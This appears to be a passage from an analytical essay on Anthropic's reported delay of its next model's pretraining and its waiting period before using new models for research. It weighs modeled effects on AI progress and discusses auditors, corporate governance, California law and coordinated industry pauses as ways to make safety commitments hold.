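On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. No published trigger had required the delay, and no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably do what its developers intend. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is neither feasible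 nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to do it safely.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

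The shorter wait may matter more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

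The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of its length, though Lifland thinks the modeled figure is slightly low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still develop methods that improve the next model once training starts. Waiting before using a new model for research, by contrast, slows the research itself. The figures for these waits assume that developers apply them to every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress, which one company's experiment does not guarantee.

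The delay could still be useful even if it has only a small effect on the date of dangerous capabilities. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may be enough to do some of that. Its value depends on how much safer the next model is in January than it would have been in November, which the AI Futures Project's estimate does not measure.

Of the four explanations, changed aims best fits Amodei's account, in the mild sense that Anthropic raised its standard and decided that its next models needed more security and alignment than it then had. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader suggested that a delay would now set Anthropic back less because Chinese developers were falling behind and OpenAI had also had to slow down. Another asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural break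 between training runs. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation from the announcement. But Amodei says that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that paused only when doing so did it no harm would have no reason to emphasise the setback.

The delay also complicates an earlier criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI. A month later, Anthropic slowed one part of its work on its own. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still objects that a company that races to the front to set a good example makes its rivals race too, and a six-week delay does little to answer that objection.

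### What could make a trigger hold

An outside auditor can stop a company from being the only judge of whether it has reached its own threshold. Anthropic's reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees also have no financial stake, must approve them. The reviewers see nearly everything and have 30 days to comment publicly. Because the 14-day wait is shorter, the company could start using a new model for research before an outside reviewer had finished with it. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, which would shorten the detection delay.

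Auditors can report that a company has broken its promise, but they can't carry out the promise themselves. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so Anthropic passes if it changes its policy properly and then follows the new version.

When a company publishes its reasons for changing a commitment, outsiders can better judge whether it has learned something new. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and explains most changes. It also says it will try not to lower its safety goals just because it has failed to reach them, which would be the most tempting bad reason to lower them. But it describes these goals as less than hard commitments, and it usually leaves out the evidence for its reasons. For version 3.0, it could have stated what it assumed about competitors in 2023 and in 2026, and what would make it restore the original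 promise.

The company's ownership offers some protection against changed aims. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so new shareholders can't easily force the company to drop a safeguard. But the board approves changes to the safety policy and only has to consult the trust. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The arrangement therefore protects the founders' aims from outsiders, but it can't hold the founders to a promise if they change their minds.

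Law can make a company's commitments harder to abandon. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days, though they can still make the change. Where Anthropic's legal obligations differ from its own policy, it keeps them in separate documents, so not every promise in the policy is enforceable. Amodei now proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for research, and would let an agency extend the wait. A company couldn't shorten that wait by revising its own policy, and it would have less reason to want to because its American rivals would have to wait too.

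Agreements with rivals most directly address the reason Anthropic gave for ending the unconditional pause. There is some basis for such an agreement. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown.

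Developers who promise to pause only if others do can all keep their promises without anyone pausing. In the table of lone and joint pauses, two developers who both adopt the third policy may both carry on forever, each waiting for the other. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards has the same weakness, because it does not apply if even one of them lacks strong safeguards. An agreement therefore has to name a trigger that starts everyone's pause at once, such as a finding by an evaluator they all accept.

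A conditional commitment also has to cover enough developers. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international deal. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* raises two difficult questions about a proposed treaty of this kind: whether countries that race to the brink could stop there, and how they would verify that the others had stopped. Verification matters even between two companies. If a developer pauses because it wrongly believes its rival has paused, its regret in the table is 10, the same as if it had promised to pause whatever its rival did.
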